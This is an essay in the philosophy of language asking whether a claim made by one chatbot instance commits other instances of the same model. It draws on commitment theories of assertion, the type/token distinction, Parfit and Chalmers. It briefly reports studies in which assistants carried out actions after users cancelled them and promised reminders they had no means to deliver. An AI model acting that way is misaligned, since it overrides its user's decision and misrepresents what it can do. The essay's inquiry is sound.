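# Does a claim made by one chatbot instance bind every other instance of the same model?

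## Assertoric commitments, model weights and running instances

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern these predictions. The company that runs the chatbot uses the same weights for all its users at once, but each conversation is a separate run of the model, called an instance. Many philosophers of language hold that a person who asserts something, meaning they put it forward as true to someone, must answer for it afterwards. When a chatbot makes the assertion, it is unclear which entity would have to answer for it.

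Suppose Ana asks a chatbot about an old manuscript, and instance A tells her that it dates from 1611. Ben asks the same chatbot, and instance B, which runs on the same weights, tells him that it dates from 1613. The next day Ana opens a new conversation with instance C and asks what evidence supports the 1611 date. Must C defend or withdraw A's claim, and must B, which gave Ben a different date? If A, B and C were one archivist, that archivist could hardly dismiss Ana's question because a day had passed, and would also have to explain why Ben was given a different date. If they were three archivists, C could truthfully say that it had nothing to do with the claim. Instances of one model are partly like one archivist and partly like three.

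### What a speaker takes on by asserting

Commitment accounts define assertion by its consequences for the speaker. In an early version, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) held, according to *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility*, that whoever asserts a proposition takes responsibility for its truth. He compared asserting to signing a contract or taking a binding oath. John MacFarlane, who calls such theories "commitment views", listed the commitments in *Making Sense of Relative Truth* (2005). The speaker must withdraw the claim once someone shows it to be untrue, justify it when appropriately challenged, and accept responsibility if someone else acts on it and it proves untrue. MacFarlane later described these commitments as "downstream" of the speech act. Whether A should have given Ana a date is an upstream matter.

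Neri Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, criticizes writers on the subject for using "commitment" to mean two different things, and distinguishes the two. One is accountability, the speaker's liability to blame or sanction if the claim proves false. If the manuscript turns out to date from 1640, Ana may reproach whoever told her it was from 1611, and others may trust that source less. No formal rules set these penalties, which are mostly losses of reputation. Marsili thinks the prospect of them does much to deter false claims.

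The other component is discursive responsibility, the duty to defend a claim when someone challenges it. If Ana asks "How do you know?", the speaker has to offer evidence, point to someone whose word it relied on, or withdraw the claim, which ends the duty. Robert Brandom counts only an assertion incompatible with the original claim as a challenge. Marsili finds that too narrow and also counts questions about whether the claim is true. "The manuscript dates from 1613" is incompatible with the earlier date, so if A and B are different speakers, B's sentence can serve as a challenge to A even under Brandom's rule. If they are the same speaker, that speaker has contradicted itself and has to withdraw one of the dates.

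A guess commits the speaker to less than an assertion does. If A had replied "my guess would be 1611", Ana could fairly ask what prompted the guess, but she could not insist on proof, since A could properly answer "I don't know, I was only guessing". Marsili uses this contrast to show that accountability can occur without discursive responsibility. In his example, someone at a dinner between co-workers maliciously "bets" that two absent colleagues are in bed together, while knowing that they stayed away for innocent reasons. Nobody can demand that the speaker prove a bet, but the speaker deserves criticism for making it. Discursive responsibility can also occur without accountability. A debater who agrees to defend Jonathan Swift's satirical proposal for eating children must produce arguments when pressed, but it would be silly to blame the debater because the thesis is false.

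Marsili's definition assigns both components to a single speaker. This is natural for human beings, because the person with the reputation to lose is also the person who can be asked for reasons. It is less obvious for a chatbot. People judge a model's reliability across thousands of conversations, so accountability might belong with the weights, while the ability to explain a particular remark might exist only in the conversation where it occurred. A theory made for people did not need to address whether one entity must have both.

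Marsili does not think that commitment is enough for assertion. On his definition, to assert something a speaker must also utter a sentence with that content and thereby present it as true. He adds these conditions because people acquire commitments to many things they never assert, such as the logical consequences of what they have said. So although B never asserted that the manuscript dates from 1611, B might still be committed to that date if commitments attach to something that A and B have in common.

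Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) distinguishes commitment to a claim from entitlement to it, which requires adequate grounds. Someone who guesses a manuscript's date and asserts it is as committed to the claim as a palaeographer would be, but only the palaeographer can give adequate grounds when asked. Brandom also held that an assertion licenses other people to repeat it. If Ana enters the date 1611 in a catalogue on someone else's word and a colleague objects, she may refer the colleague to her source, who must then justify the date.

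This handing back is awkward with a chatbot. Suppose Ana had pasted a photograph of the manuscript's last page into her conversation with A, and A took its date from an inscription there. C never received the photograph. If the weights have the commitment, C inherits a duty to defend a date for which it has no evidence, and honesty may require it to withdraw a claim that was well founded. If the commitment stayed with A, Ana's colleague can ask A to defend the date only if Ana kept the old conversation.

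### One commitment store or many

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher and logician Charles Hamblin described dialogues as rule-governed exchanges in which each participant has a commitment store, a running list of the statements to which that participant is committed. Making a statement adds it to the speaker's store and, in his main system, to the hearer's as well unless the hearer objects. Withdrawing a statement removes it. A speaker who is supposed to stay consistent needs this record to check new statements against earlier ones. Hamblin distinguished commitments from beliefs, because people are committed to what they say even when they do not believe it.

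Each participant has one store, so the problem about A, B and C becomes how many stores there are on the chatbot's side. The two simplest answers would give the following lists.

| Moment | One store for the weights | One store for each instance |
|---|---|---|
| After A's reply to Ana | 1611 | A: 1611 |
| After B's reply to Ben | 1611, 1613 | A: 1611; B: 1613 |
| When Ana opens C | 1611, 1613 | A: 1611; B: 1613; C: empty |

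If all instances share one commitment store, the chatbot has contradicted itself by the end of the first day, although neither Ana nor Ben could know it. C starts its conversation committed to two incompatible dates and owes Ana or Ben a withdrawal. If each instance has its own store, the only problem is that two speakers disagree, and Ana is complaining to C about a claim it did not make.

Both results are awkward. A widely used model answers the same question many times a day, and some of its answers will differ, so a single store would fill up with contradictions that no participant in any conversation had noticed. Separate stores make commitments very easy to escape. If Ana closes the window and opens another, she can no longer reach the instance that told her 1611, and the new one has the same name and manner but starts with an empty store. Ana's own commitments carry over between conversations,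 so if she accepted the date on Monday, it is still in her store on Tuesday.

### What a speaker owes the hearer, and what anyone may demand

A promise is the clearest case of a commitment owed to somebody in particular. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, used this feature to test chat assistants that serve a team in one shared channel. They write a commitment as ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, meaning that agent A owes creditor y the action α once condition φ holds. If the assistant promises Alice to book a room once the agenda is final, only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by the operator's policy, can release the promise. Her manager cannot do so by rank alone.

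Assertions are only partly like that. A gave the date to Ana, so she has the best claim to an explanation. She can also drop the matter by saying "never mind", which ends the demand for reasons in that conversation. But this would not make 1611 correct, and a reader of her catalogue who discovered the mistake could still criticise the source. Under Marsili's notion of accountability, any member of the linguistic community may criticise a false claim, so Ben, who was never party to the conversation, may complain of A's date as freely as Ana may.

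Who has the commitment and to whom it is due are separate questions, and they affect B and C differently. C is talking to Ana, the same hearer as before, so if C also counts as the same speaker, she keeps her full right to an explanation. B is talking to Ben, whom nobody had told the date was 1611. Even if the weights bear the commitment, Ben has no personal claim to reasons for that date. He has only the general complaint that anyone has, though he can fairly add that the same source gave him 1613.

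Wei and colleagues also arrived at something close to Hamblin's store as an engineering fix. After the creditor had directly cancelled a promised action, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, still carried it out in 69% of runs, often having acknowledged the cancellation a few turns earlier. When the researchers had the assistant keep a written ledger of its promises, this error disappeared in four of the five models they tested. In their setting, many people talk to one assistant in one channel, so a single ledger can sit in the text the assistant reads. But Ana and Ben have separate conversations, and a ledger in one is not visible in the other.

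A promise can also fail because nothing will be running when it falls due. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" when they have no tool that could deliver the reminder and will not run again until the user writes. Four small open models made errors of this general sort in 45.9% of responses when they had no suitable tool and no notice of its absence; a leading commercial-grade model did so in 4.4%. Assertions are less vulnerable to this problem, because discursive responsibility falls due only when somebody asks, and asking makes the model run. If Ana returns to the old conversation, A can reply, but a problem arises if she asks in a different one.

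### What parallel instances share

A single processor can work on several conversations in parallel, and successive turns of one conversation may go to servers in different states. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) therefore distinguishes physical instances from virtual ones. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model at a given time. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, regardless of which machine does each step. A, B and C are virtual instances.

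At every turn of a conversation, the model receives the whole exchange so far, laid out much like a script with each party marked. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes this loop and points out that no computation happens between turns. The random draw alone can account for the two dates. Even if Ana and Ben typed exactly the same question, A could answer with one year and B with the other, provided the weights gave some probability to each. "1611" then becomes part of the text that shapes everything A produces afterwards, but it has no influence on B.

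A running conversation has internal state of its own in addition to its text. As the model processes each token, its attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones) store a key vector, which works like an index entry, and a value vector, which holds the information itself. The model uses these stored vectors when it processes later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's leading systems. By token 101, each prediction draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, from 8 heads in each of 80 layers across 100 earlier positions.

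A and B therefore have identical weights. They often have the same system prompt too, which is the text an operator places before each conversation, though two companies building products on the same model will usually write their own. They do not share the conversation text or the internal state built from it, and B's run would have been the same if Ana had never written to A.

Shanahan and Singler describe a long role play in which Claude 3 Opus began to raise objections, including a worry about the effect on people it would talk to afterwards. Shanahan, who was conducting the role play, appealed to this isolation, answering that the instance would cease to exist when the conversation ended and that nothing would carry over. The role play then resumed. On the systems of early 2024, he was right that the conversation would have no causal effect on later ones. That leaves open whether something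 said in it could still be held against Claude, since users call every instance "Claude".

However, conversations can end up in the data for later training, so a trace may reach future weights after weeks or months. Shanahan and Singler also note that releases after early 2024 relax some of these limits. If a product saves notes about Ana and inserts them into her next conversation, C will have some record of what A told her, but B, which is talking to Ben, will still have none. Several things could therefore be called the speaker, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) separates the abstract model, the runtime execution, the conversation or thread, and the surrounding software scaffold.

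### Whether chatbots assert at all

Several philosophers would object that A has not claimed anything, so there is no commitment to assign. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that an asserter's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that those who deal with the asserter be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and that one fine-tuned for correctness may pass it but still fails the second. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and treats chatbot text as literally meaningless, because widely accepted theories of meaning require communicative intentions or speakers who follow conventions, and chatbots have neither. He thinks that users engage in make-believe and can learn from it, much as one learns where the town of Crotone is from hearing that it lies on the arch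 of the Italian boot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, note that "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and that the speaker's intention decides which. They argue that all language depends on intentions in this way and that language models lack the right ones. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) takes a milder view. It grants that each side's contributions shape the other's, but denies that language models can automatically be given the responsibilities of a human speaker.

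Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position. Chatbots do much of what asserters do, since they give reasons when challenged and retract unsupported claims, and Williams and Bayne think the objections mostly show that the relevant capacities are partial. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day, and call such speech proto-assertion. They also reject the view that a chatbot speaks as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to buy flour, because a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's role. The skeptics may be right about all of this, but we can still ask, about Ana and Ben, what would have the commitments if these outputs came close enough to assertions to carry them. The arguments against chatbot assertion mostly concern whether chatbots meet the conditions for it, and they leave that question open.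 Some of them even depend on the answer, because one cannot test whether a thing is open to sanction without first deciding whether the thing is the weights or the instance. Mallory's make-believe account also needs an answer if Ana is to know whether the character she talks to on Tuesday is the one who gave her the date on Monday.

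## Can a type make a claim, or only its tokens?

Ana and Ben talked to the same chatbot in one sense and to different chatbots in another. Two neighbours who each own a Honda Civic also drive the same car in one sense, but neither is responsible for the other's parking fines. The usual terms for these two senses come from a short passage Peirce wrote in 1906 about counting words, which Liebesman quotes almost in full in *Types and Tokens*. A page of print might have twenty "the"s on it, and someone estimating the length of a book would count all twenty. But the English language has only one word "the". Peirce called the one word a type and each of the twenty a token. A token is a single thing or event, found in one place at one time.

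Peirce thought that nobody can see a type on a page or hear it in a voice, and that people can use a type only by embodying it in a token. He denied that types exist, but only in the sense that they do not react with their surroundings.

On this scheme a model is a type, and A, B and C are tokens of it. Tokens of one type can differ widely. Linda Wetzel's *Types and Tokens* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) lists two current spellings and eighteen older ones for the noun "color", and four pronunciations of "schedule". People also misspell and mispronounce words without using different ones. Wetzel concludes that the tokens of a word need have nothing interesting in common beyond being tokens of that word. The instances of a model are more uniform because they all run on the same billions of numerical weights. If commitments can pass between the tokens of any type at all, a language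 model ought to be a favourable case.

### Four things called "the weights"

People use "the weights" for at least four things, and only one of them is a type.

The phrase can mean an abstract array of particular numbers in a particular order. Like the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the array has no location, and it remains the same however many people write it down. This array is the type. Changing a single number gives a different array, so a company that retrains its chatbot has switched to another array even if it keeps the old name. A word, by contrast, can survive a change in spelling, as when "dout" became "doubt". People who say "ChatGPT told me" probably mean something more like a word than an array.

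Someone else may mean a stored file on a particular disk. This is a token of the array, and it can sit for years without any program reading it. The file, too, is a language model only together with a program that reads its numbers in the right way. Similarly, Philip Hugly and Charles Sayward argued in 1981 that a mark is a token of an expression only relative to a language and a system for writing it down, such as Morse code.

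An engineer may mean a loaded copy, which is the numbers held in the working memory of particular processors, ready for use. This is also a token of the array, but A is a virtual instance, not a loaded copy.

Finally, "the weights" may refer to all the loaded copies taken together. This collection is a physical thing spread over many buildings, so it is not a type in Peirce's sense. It is not a token of the array either, just as a shelf with a hundred copies of *War and Peace* is not a copy of *War and Peace*.

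Instances A, B and C are tokens of a different sort from files and loaded copies. A song has both printed scores and performances, and an instance resembles a performance. Liebesman treats performances as the standard tokens of a song and leaves open whether scores are tokens too. If the weights bear A's commitment, the serious candidates are the array and the whole collection of copies, because a file in storage does nothing and Ana's conversation need not stay on one loaded copy.

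### From A up to the model, and from the model down to B

People who think instance A's claim binds instance B usually reason that A and B are the same model. This reasoning has two steps.

1. A told Ana that the manuscript dates from 1611, so A is committed to that date.
2. Whatever an instance is committed to, its model is committed to (the upward step).
3. Whatever a model is committed to, each of its instances is committed to (the downward step).
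4. Therefore B is committed to 1611.

The argument is valid. It applies equally to C and to every other instance that anyone will ever run, and a parallel argument starting from B's claim commits A to 1613. If both steps hold for a property, then whenever one token has it, all of them do, so the tokens can never differ in that property. Anyone who accepts both steps for commitments has already accepted that two instances of a model cannot have different commitments, which is very nearly the conclusion, so each step needs its own support.

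Most of what happens to a token does not happen to its type. If Ana backs her Honda Civic into a post, her car has a dent, but the Civic as a type does not. Yet people do learn about types by looking at tokens, and someone who has examined one Civic can usually say where the fuel cap is on the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger explained which observations carry over by distinguishing projectible questions, such as "What is its freezing point?", from individuating questions, such as "Where was it on June 13th, 2005?". Testing one sample of a substance can establish the freezing point of every sample, but each sample has its own location. On his view, a type is a model of its tokens only with respect to projectible questions.

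"What did it tell Ana on Monday?" looks like an individuating question. A related question, how likely the chatbot is to answer "1611" given a certain photograph and wording, is projectible. The answer is the same for A, B and C if they run with the same settings, and it is fair to attribute it to the model. We can therefore infer something about B from A, but only how likely B is to make the claim. Similarly, Ana may be almost certain to say she locked the door if anyone asks, but she has not given anyone her word until she says it.

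Richard Wollheim, writing about works of art in 1968, proposed a more generous rule for when a type shares the properties of its tokens. He thought types share far more properties with their tokens than whiteness shares with white things. Every Red Flag is rectangular, and he thought the Red Flag itself is too. His condition was that the tokens must have the property because they are tokens of that type. A particular flag is rectangular because it is a Red Flag, but it is faded because somebody left it in the sun, so the Red Flag itself has not faded. A is committed to 1611 because it told Ana so, not because it is an instance of the model. Otherwise B would have had the same commitment even if A had never mentioned a date. By Wollheim's rule, the model does not share A's commitment. Wollheim also remarked that we often talk of a type "as though it were itself a kind of token", which may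 be why it seems natural to say that "Claude" said something.

A defender could save the step from instance to model by attributing a weaker property to the model. It is true of the human species that it has walked on the Moon, because a dozen people did. In the same way, one can truly say that the model has given someone the date 1611. But it doesn't follow that each member has done these things. Ben has not walked on the Moon, and B has not told anyone 1611. I suspect that much of the argument's appeal comes from reading "the model is committed" as "some instance is committed" when moving from instance to model, and as "all instances are committed" when moving from model to instance.

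The inference from type to token can also fail, even for properties that belong to the type without any such weakening. General truths allow exceptions. Dogs bark, as Liebesman notes, although basenjis do not, and "color" still starts with a "c" after a child has spelled it with a "k". In another of his examples, no token has the property at all. A composer writes a song and stipulates that it is three minutes long, but it is performed only twice, by musicians too incompetent to keep to that length. So even if the model were committed to 1611, we would need a further premise to show that B was.

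### Wrong notes

One could reply that commitments are rules, not generalizations. A basenji is an exception to the generalization that dogs bark, but a bank clerk who refuses a valid cheque drawn on his own bank is doing his job wrong, and the bank's debt still stands.

Nicholas Wolterstorff's theory of types allows for this. He classed species and works of art as norm-kinds, meaning kinds that can have both properly and improperly formed examples. A pianist who hits a wrong note in a sonata has still performed the sonata, and the note is wrong because the sonata calls for a different one. Every token of a norm-kind therefore gets from its type a standard that it may fail to meet, but a wrong note in one performance does not change the sonata.

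This is the most plausible form of the downward step. B would be bound by what the model requires, and B's "1613" would be a wrong note. But it is hard to find anything in the weights that corresponds to the score. If the weights gave "1611" a chance of 60% and "1613" a chance of 40%, both answers would be consistent with them. A closer comparison would be a concerto whose composer left the soloist to improvise the cadenza, the long solo passage near the end. What a soloist makes up on Monday is part of that performance but not of the concerto, so Tuesday's soloist can play something else.

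One or both answers give the wrong date for the manuscript. But anyone who gives a date is expected to get it right, whether or not they share weights with somebody.

A company could also set a standard for its instances by adopting a rule that each must honour what any other has told a user. An instance that ignored another's claim would then be at fault. But the obligation would come from the rule, which the company could also apply to instances of two different models.

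### Whether an abstract thing can make a claim

If both steps could be repaired, the bearer in the middle would still be a type, and most philosophers take types to be abstract. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the things users talk to are virtual entities tied to conversation threads, and not abstract models or pieces of hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one of his reasons is that a model is an abstract object that need not be realized anywhere in the world. Another is that a model does not change during a conversation, as an instance does. (He also thinks that models behave too differently in different contexts, which matters for choosing among rival speakers.)

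These reasons apply to assertion at least as strongly as to belief. Asserting something is an act, done at a particular time and addressed to a particular hearer. An array of numbers never acts, and it would have been the same array if nobody had ever loaded it onto a machine.

An unchanging thing can gain or lose a status. The number seven can become Ana's lucky number on Monday and stop being so on Friday. So the fact that commitments come and go does not by itself show that an unchanging thing can't acquire one. Brandom thinks commitments are roughly this kind of social status, which the members of a community create by treating one another as committed. If he is right, the nature of an array doesn't prevent a community from keeping a list of claims that the array is committed to.

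The array cannot answer for the claims on that list, because it can neither defend nor withdraw them. An instance might do so on the array's behalf, but then one has to explain what authorizes that instance to speak for all the others. Companies, which also cannot act for themselves, solve this problem with rules that name directors and specify what they may sign, but nobody has appointed C to speak for the weights.

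Some philosophers think that songs and words, unlike numbers, are abstract artifacts, which have no location but do have a beginning and a history. "Hey Jude" did not exist before its composer wrote it, and a word's spelling can change over the centuries. A trained model seems more like a song or a word than like the number seven, and if it is an artifact that survives retraining, it can change too. This answers the objection about change, but it does not show that the model is an agent, since songs and words do not act. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes a conception of chatbots that attaches selfhood to the underlying model. Even on that conception, the model is active only when it runs on physical computers, and each of its simultaneous instances is a further candidate for being a self.

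### The sum of all running copies

Another way around the objection is to choose a concrete bearer. Ben Caplan and Carl Matheson hold that a musical work is the fusion of its performances, one scattered object with the performances as its parts. Someone who attends a concert hears the work by hearing a part of it. If a chatbot were like that, the speaker would consist of all the running copies of the model, and A's conversation would be one small part of what that speaker does.

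The upward step now looks much better, because what a part does often counts as done by the whole. When Ana's hand signs a lease, Ana has signed it. The downward step is no better than before, since Ana owes the rent and her hand does not, even though it may write the cheque. B would then not be committed to 1611. At most, B would be a part through which the larger speaker could defend or withdraw the claim. This is less than the two-step argument was meant to show, but it might be enough for Ana, who mainly wants somebody to explain the date.

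It is also unclear what the sum includes. If it includes only the copies running on Monday, Ana faces a different sum on Tuesday, after the company has shut some machines down and started others. If it extends through time, it includes conversations that haven't happened yet. Liebesman raises a related worry about songs. A song with two performances might have had many more, but those two performances could not have been more than two. Similarly, a model might have run for fewer users and still have been the same model. And when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3, the sum includes copies on strangers' computers. A hobbyist's copy in one country could then put a company's chatbot in another country under an obligation.

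The larger problem is that many philosophers who believe in sums allow any things at all to have one, so that Ana's left shoe and the Moon make up an object. Nobody would hold that object to a claim. Ana's hand and mouth belong to one speaker because of how they are connected, and a sum of running copies would need some comparable unity to be a speaker. Chalmers similarly requires that whatever we talk to be a single unified system.

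What one part says should at least be able to affect what another part does, but A and B can't affect each other this way while they run. They are alike because both were copied from one original, and a correction made to one doesn't change the other. Identical twins are also alike because they share an origin, and neither owes the other's debts.

The connection can be quite loose, as it is in organizations. A branch of a bank may have to honour a cheque even if no clerk there has heard of the person who wrote it. But the branches keep common accounts, and the bank's management has authorized the clerks to act for it. A chatbot's operator could provide both by keeping a shared record of claims and adopting a policy of standing by them. The sum of instances would then have the unity it needs, but that unity would come from the operator, and copies of the same weights run by others would not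 be part of it.

### Copied people

In *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams defended the view that persons are material bodies, but conceded that an objection about copying might force him to qualify it. If a machine could record all the information in someone's brain and print it into several other bodies, he suggested, we could call the resulting people tokens of one person-type. That type would not itself be a body, although each of its tokens would be.

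Williams asked what it would be like to love the type. If there were many copies of a woman called Mary Smith, loving her would be rather like loving an opera. Someone who wants to hear *Figaro* will go to a poor provincial performance if there is no other, and the lover of Mary Smith would settle for a run-down copy who lived nearby. Williams thought that much of what we call loving a person would be lost if we loved types instead of particular people.

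Debts seem to me to work the same way as love. If one Mary Smith borrows money from Ana, Ana cannot collect it from another Mary Smith. All tokens of the type may share a character, a sense of humour and a set of opinions, but only the token that borrowed the money owes it. On this view, nobody is bound by another's word just because they are copies.

Derek Parfit (1984) discusses the issue in *Reasons and Persons* under the heading "Am I a Token or a Type?". His best-known story points towards "token". In one version, a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica of him on Mars, leaving the original alive. When the traveller pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, and Parfit has the traveller conclude that "he is one person, and I am another". In Parfit's terms, the two are qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same person).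 If a speaker is numerically one person, what the traveller says after the scan does not commit the replica.

But Parfit also argued that numerical identity matters less than we suppose, and that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. The replica loves the traveller's wife and has all his intentions, including finishing the book he was writing. Someone who accepts this may well think the replica should also take on the traveller's obligations, such as delivering the book to his publisher.

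Even then, the timing of the copying matters. The replica seems to remember what the traveller promised before the scan but knows nothing of what he promised after it. A and B both start from the trained model as it was before either conversation, so A's remark to Ana is like a promise made after the scan. If someone instead copied Ana's whole conversation after A had given the date and continued it in two separate windows, each continuation would contain the claim. On Parfit's reasoning, each would have some reason to stand by it, although neither is numerically the original. So his view supports a kind of inherited commitment, but the commitment is passed on by copying the conversation, and sharing weights is not enough.

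The computational linguist David Schlangen (2025) argues in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* that language models do not assert, because assertion requires personhood and they are not persons. For him, the problem therefore arises before the question of who is bound. In a table comparing humans and chatbots, he describes a human person as individually instantiated, self-maintaining and impossible to recover after death. For chatbots, he replaces "individually instantiated" with "type/token confusion" and adds that other people maintain them and can restore them from a backup. He calls what chatbots produce assertion′, a lesser act that can change what a hearer believes but has no enforceable effect on the speaker, so the hearer is not entitled to rely on it.

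Schlangen acknowledges that the other side can keep his first premise and reverse the argument: if assertion requires personhood and language models assert, then they are persons. The more relevant question for Ana and Ben is whether type/token confusion is a reason to deny that chatbots assert. If the confusion is only in users, who don't know whether they are dealing with the type or a token, clearer terms would remove it. It would count against assertion only if nothing about the chatbot settled whether the type or a token was speaking. Parfit's traveller suggests that copying alone does not leave this unsettled. After the scan there are two of him, and he can still tell the attendant something, defend it and take it back. If A cannot do the same, the cause is more likely to lie elsewhere in Schlangen's account, especially in his view that a speaker must have reasons to care for itself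 and so be open to sanction.

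## Is the speaker the model, the running instance or the conversation?

People who talk to the same chatbot for weeks sometimes come to believe that a new being has emerged from the conversation. Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from such people and calls the beings they describe "Aura". Chalmers wants to know what these people have been talking to. The answer also matters to Ana, because whatever she talked to on Monday seems to be what told her 1611.

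Chalmers considers four candidates: the model, the hardware instance (which Beckmann and Butlin call a physical instance), the virtual instance, such as A or B, and the thread. A thread is a chain of instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. One instance succeeds another if it receives the other's whole history, including the latest question and answer, as context. If the same instance handles two turns in a row, it succeeds itself. Chalmers compares succession to memory.

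The virtual instance and the thread coincide as long as one model serves the whole conversation. They differ when a company's software passes the conversation from one model to another, as GPT-5's did when it sent some messages to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasoned at length. Chalmers counts such a conversation as a single thread, and the thread is his preferred candidate for the speaker.

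He judges the candidates by five criteria, which Beckmann and Butlin list. The interlocutor should be interactive, meaning that it processes what Ana types and produces the replies. It should also persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and be one unified system. The account should be faithful, meaning that the beliefs and desires a theorist ascribes to the interlocutor are those it appears to have. The model does badly on interactivity, since an array never acts, and on coherence, since its behaviour varies so much between conversations.

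In a talk abstract that Caltech published, Chalmers calls whatever meets his criteria "thread-bound quasi-agents". He adds "quasi-" as a precaution, since a system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whatever happens inside it. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat. Congdon objects that this standard is too low to distinguish a language model from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. That matters less here, because a speaker can be committed to a claim without believing it.

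However, the thing Ana talks to need not be the thing that has the commitment. If a solicitor writes to her offering to settle a dispute, she deals with the solicitor, but the client has to pay. Chalmers's criteria identify what Ana is talking to. They also identify what has the commitment only if the chatbot isn't speaking on someone else's behalf, as the solicitor is. Williams and Bayne think general-purpose chatbots don't speak on anyone else's behalf.

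### Machines that share conversations

Of the four candidates, the hardware instance is the easiest to rule out. A single step of the computation often runs on several graphics processors, and successive messages may go to servers in different places. Beckmann and Butlin describe a conversation whose first reply comes from New York, the next from Texas and the third from California. Suppose the New York reply gives Ana the answer 1611 and she asks, "How do you know?" On the hardware view, the machine in Texas that receives her question is a new speaker with no obligation to defend the claim, although it is still on her screen.

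Processors handle several conversations in parallel, so the machine in New York might also be answering Ana and Ben at the same time. It would then be committed to both 1611 and 1613, while a machine in the next rack would be committed to neither. Neither Ana nor Ben could find out which machine had answered them.

Beckmann and Butlin explain that the philosopher Derek Shiller separates two ways of looking for a mind in such a system. One can pick out a physical object and ask whether it works in the right way, or one can look for the right pattern of activity, whatever hardware carries it. No physical object matches one conversation, but looking for a pattern leads to the virtual instance. We already treat letters this way, since a letter is the same letter whichever postal vans carried it.

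### What attention carries from one word to the next

Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that no lasting conversational partner exists because too little connects one forward pass (one run of the computation that predicts the next token) with the next. He holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights carry over, and he calls the appearance of something more the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

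If he is right, Ana's problem is worse than a missing colleague. The sentence "The manuscript dates from 1611" took many forward passes to write, so no single pass made the claim, and no pass lasts long enough for her to ask for reasons.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a reply to Birch, compares the chatbot to an Amazon shopping cart. Servers around the world maintain the cart, and no single machine contains it, but customers can rely on finding their items in it. The cart is virtual but real. The comparison may not persuade anyone who doubts that a chatbot has a lasting mind, since a cart has no mind. But a commitment store, like a cart, is a list, and it could persist in the same way even if Birch is right about minds. The analogy is less helpful about who owns the list. The cart belongs to the customer, who will have to pay for what is in it, and we still need to know who is in that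 position for "1611".

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by examining what carries over from one forward pass to the next. The model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Particular directions in the space of these vectors correspond to meaningful features, such as "is named Michael". For each new token, an attention head forms a query, which works like a question about the preceding text, and compares it with the keys stored for earlier tokens. The head then brings in the stored values in proportion to how well the keys match. In "Michael Jordan plays", one head brings the feature for "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Other layers combine the two names and retrieve the fact that he plays basketball. Another head then carries this fact to "plays", where the model can predict "basketball".

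Some of what the heads carry resembles a plan. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude for a line of verse to rhyme with one ending in "had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, when the word had not yet appeared in the transcript. Attention then carried the feature forward, and the feature pushed each choice of word towards a line that could end in "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin call this intention-like, because the state came before the action, guided it and brought about the result it represented.

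Birch could reply that the stored vectors are a by-product of the two things he listed, since anyone with the transcript and the same weights can compute them again, and storing them only saves time. This is a fair point, and Beckmann and Butlin rely on it when they discuss what happens if a conversation changes servers. But one of their experiments suggests that the stored vectors have effects of their own. They took a conversation in which an open model, Qwen 3 32B, had drifted into talking like Aura. They left the text unchanged and shifted only the stored keys and values for the model's own words, by about 15% in 16 of its layers, towards its ordinary assistant character. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary.

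The text was identical in both conditions, so the transcript alone did not determine how the model described itself. This shows that the passes that wrote "1611" can influence later replies through something other than the visible words, but it is less clear whether this gives Ana a lasting speaker.

### When a conversation changes server or model

If Ana's conversation moves from New York to Texas, the Texas server needs the stored keys and values. Sending them would take a lot of bandwidth, so the new server usually rebuilds them by running the transcript through the model again, which is called pre-filling. With the same weights, this produces the same vectors as before, apart from tiny rounding differences. Beckmann and Butlin think one can describe this either as a new instance that starts by reconstructing its predecessor's history, or as a single instance whose internal states stop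 and start again. A rebuilt "rabbit" feature would guide the rest of the line just as the original would have.

A change of model is more drastic, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. The new model has to compute its own from the whole transcript. If the switch happens after "His hunger", the new model receives those two words but not the old model's plan, and might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models involves a succession of minds, so they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

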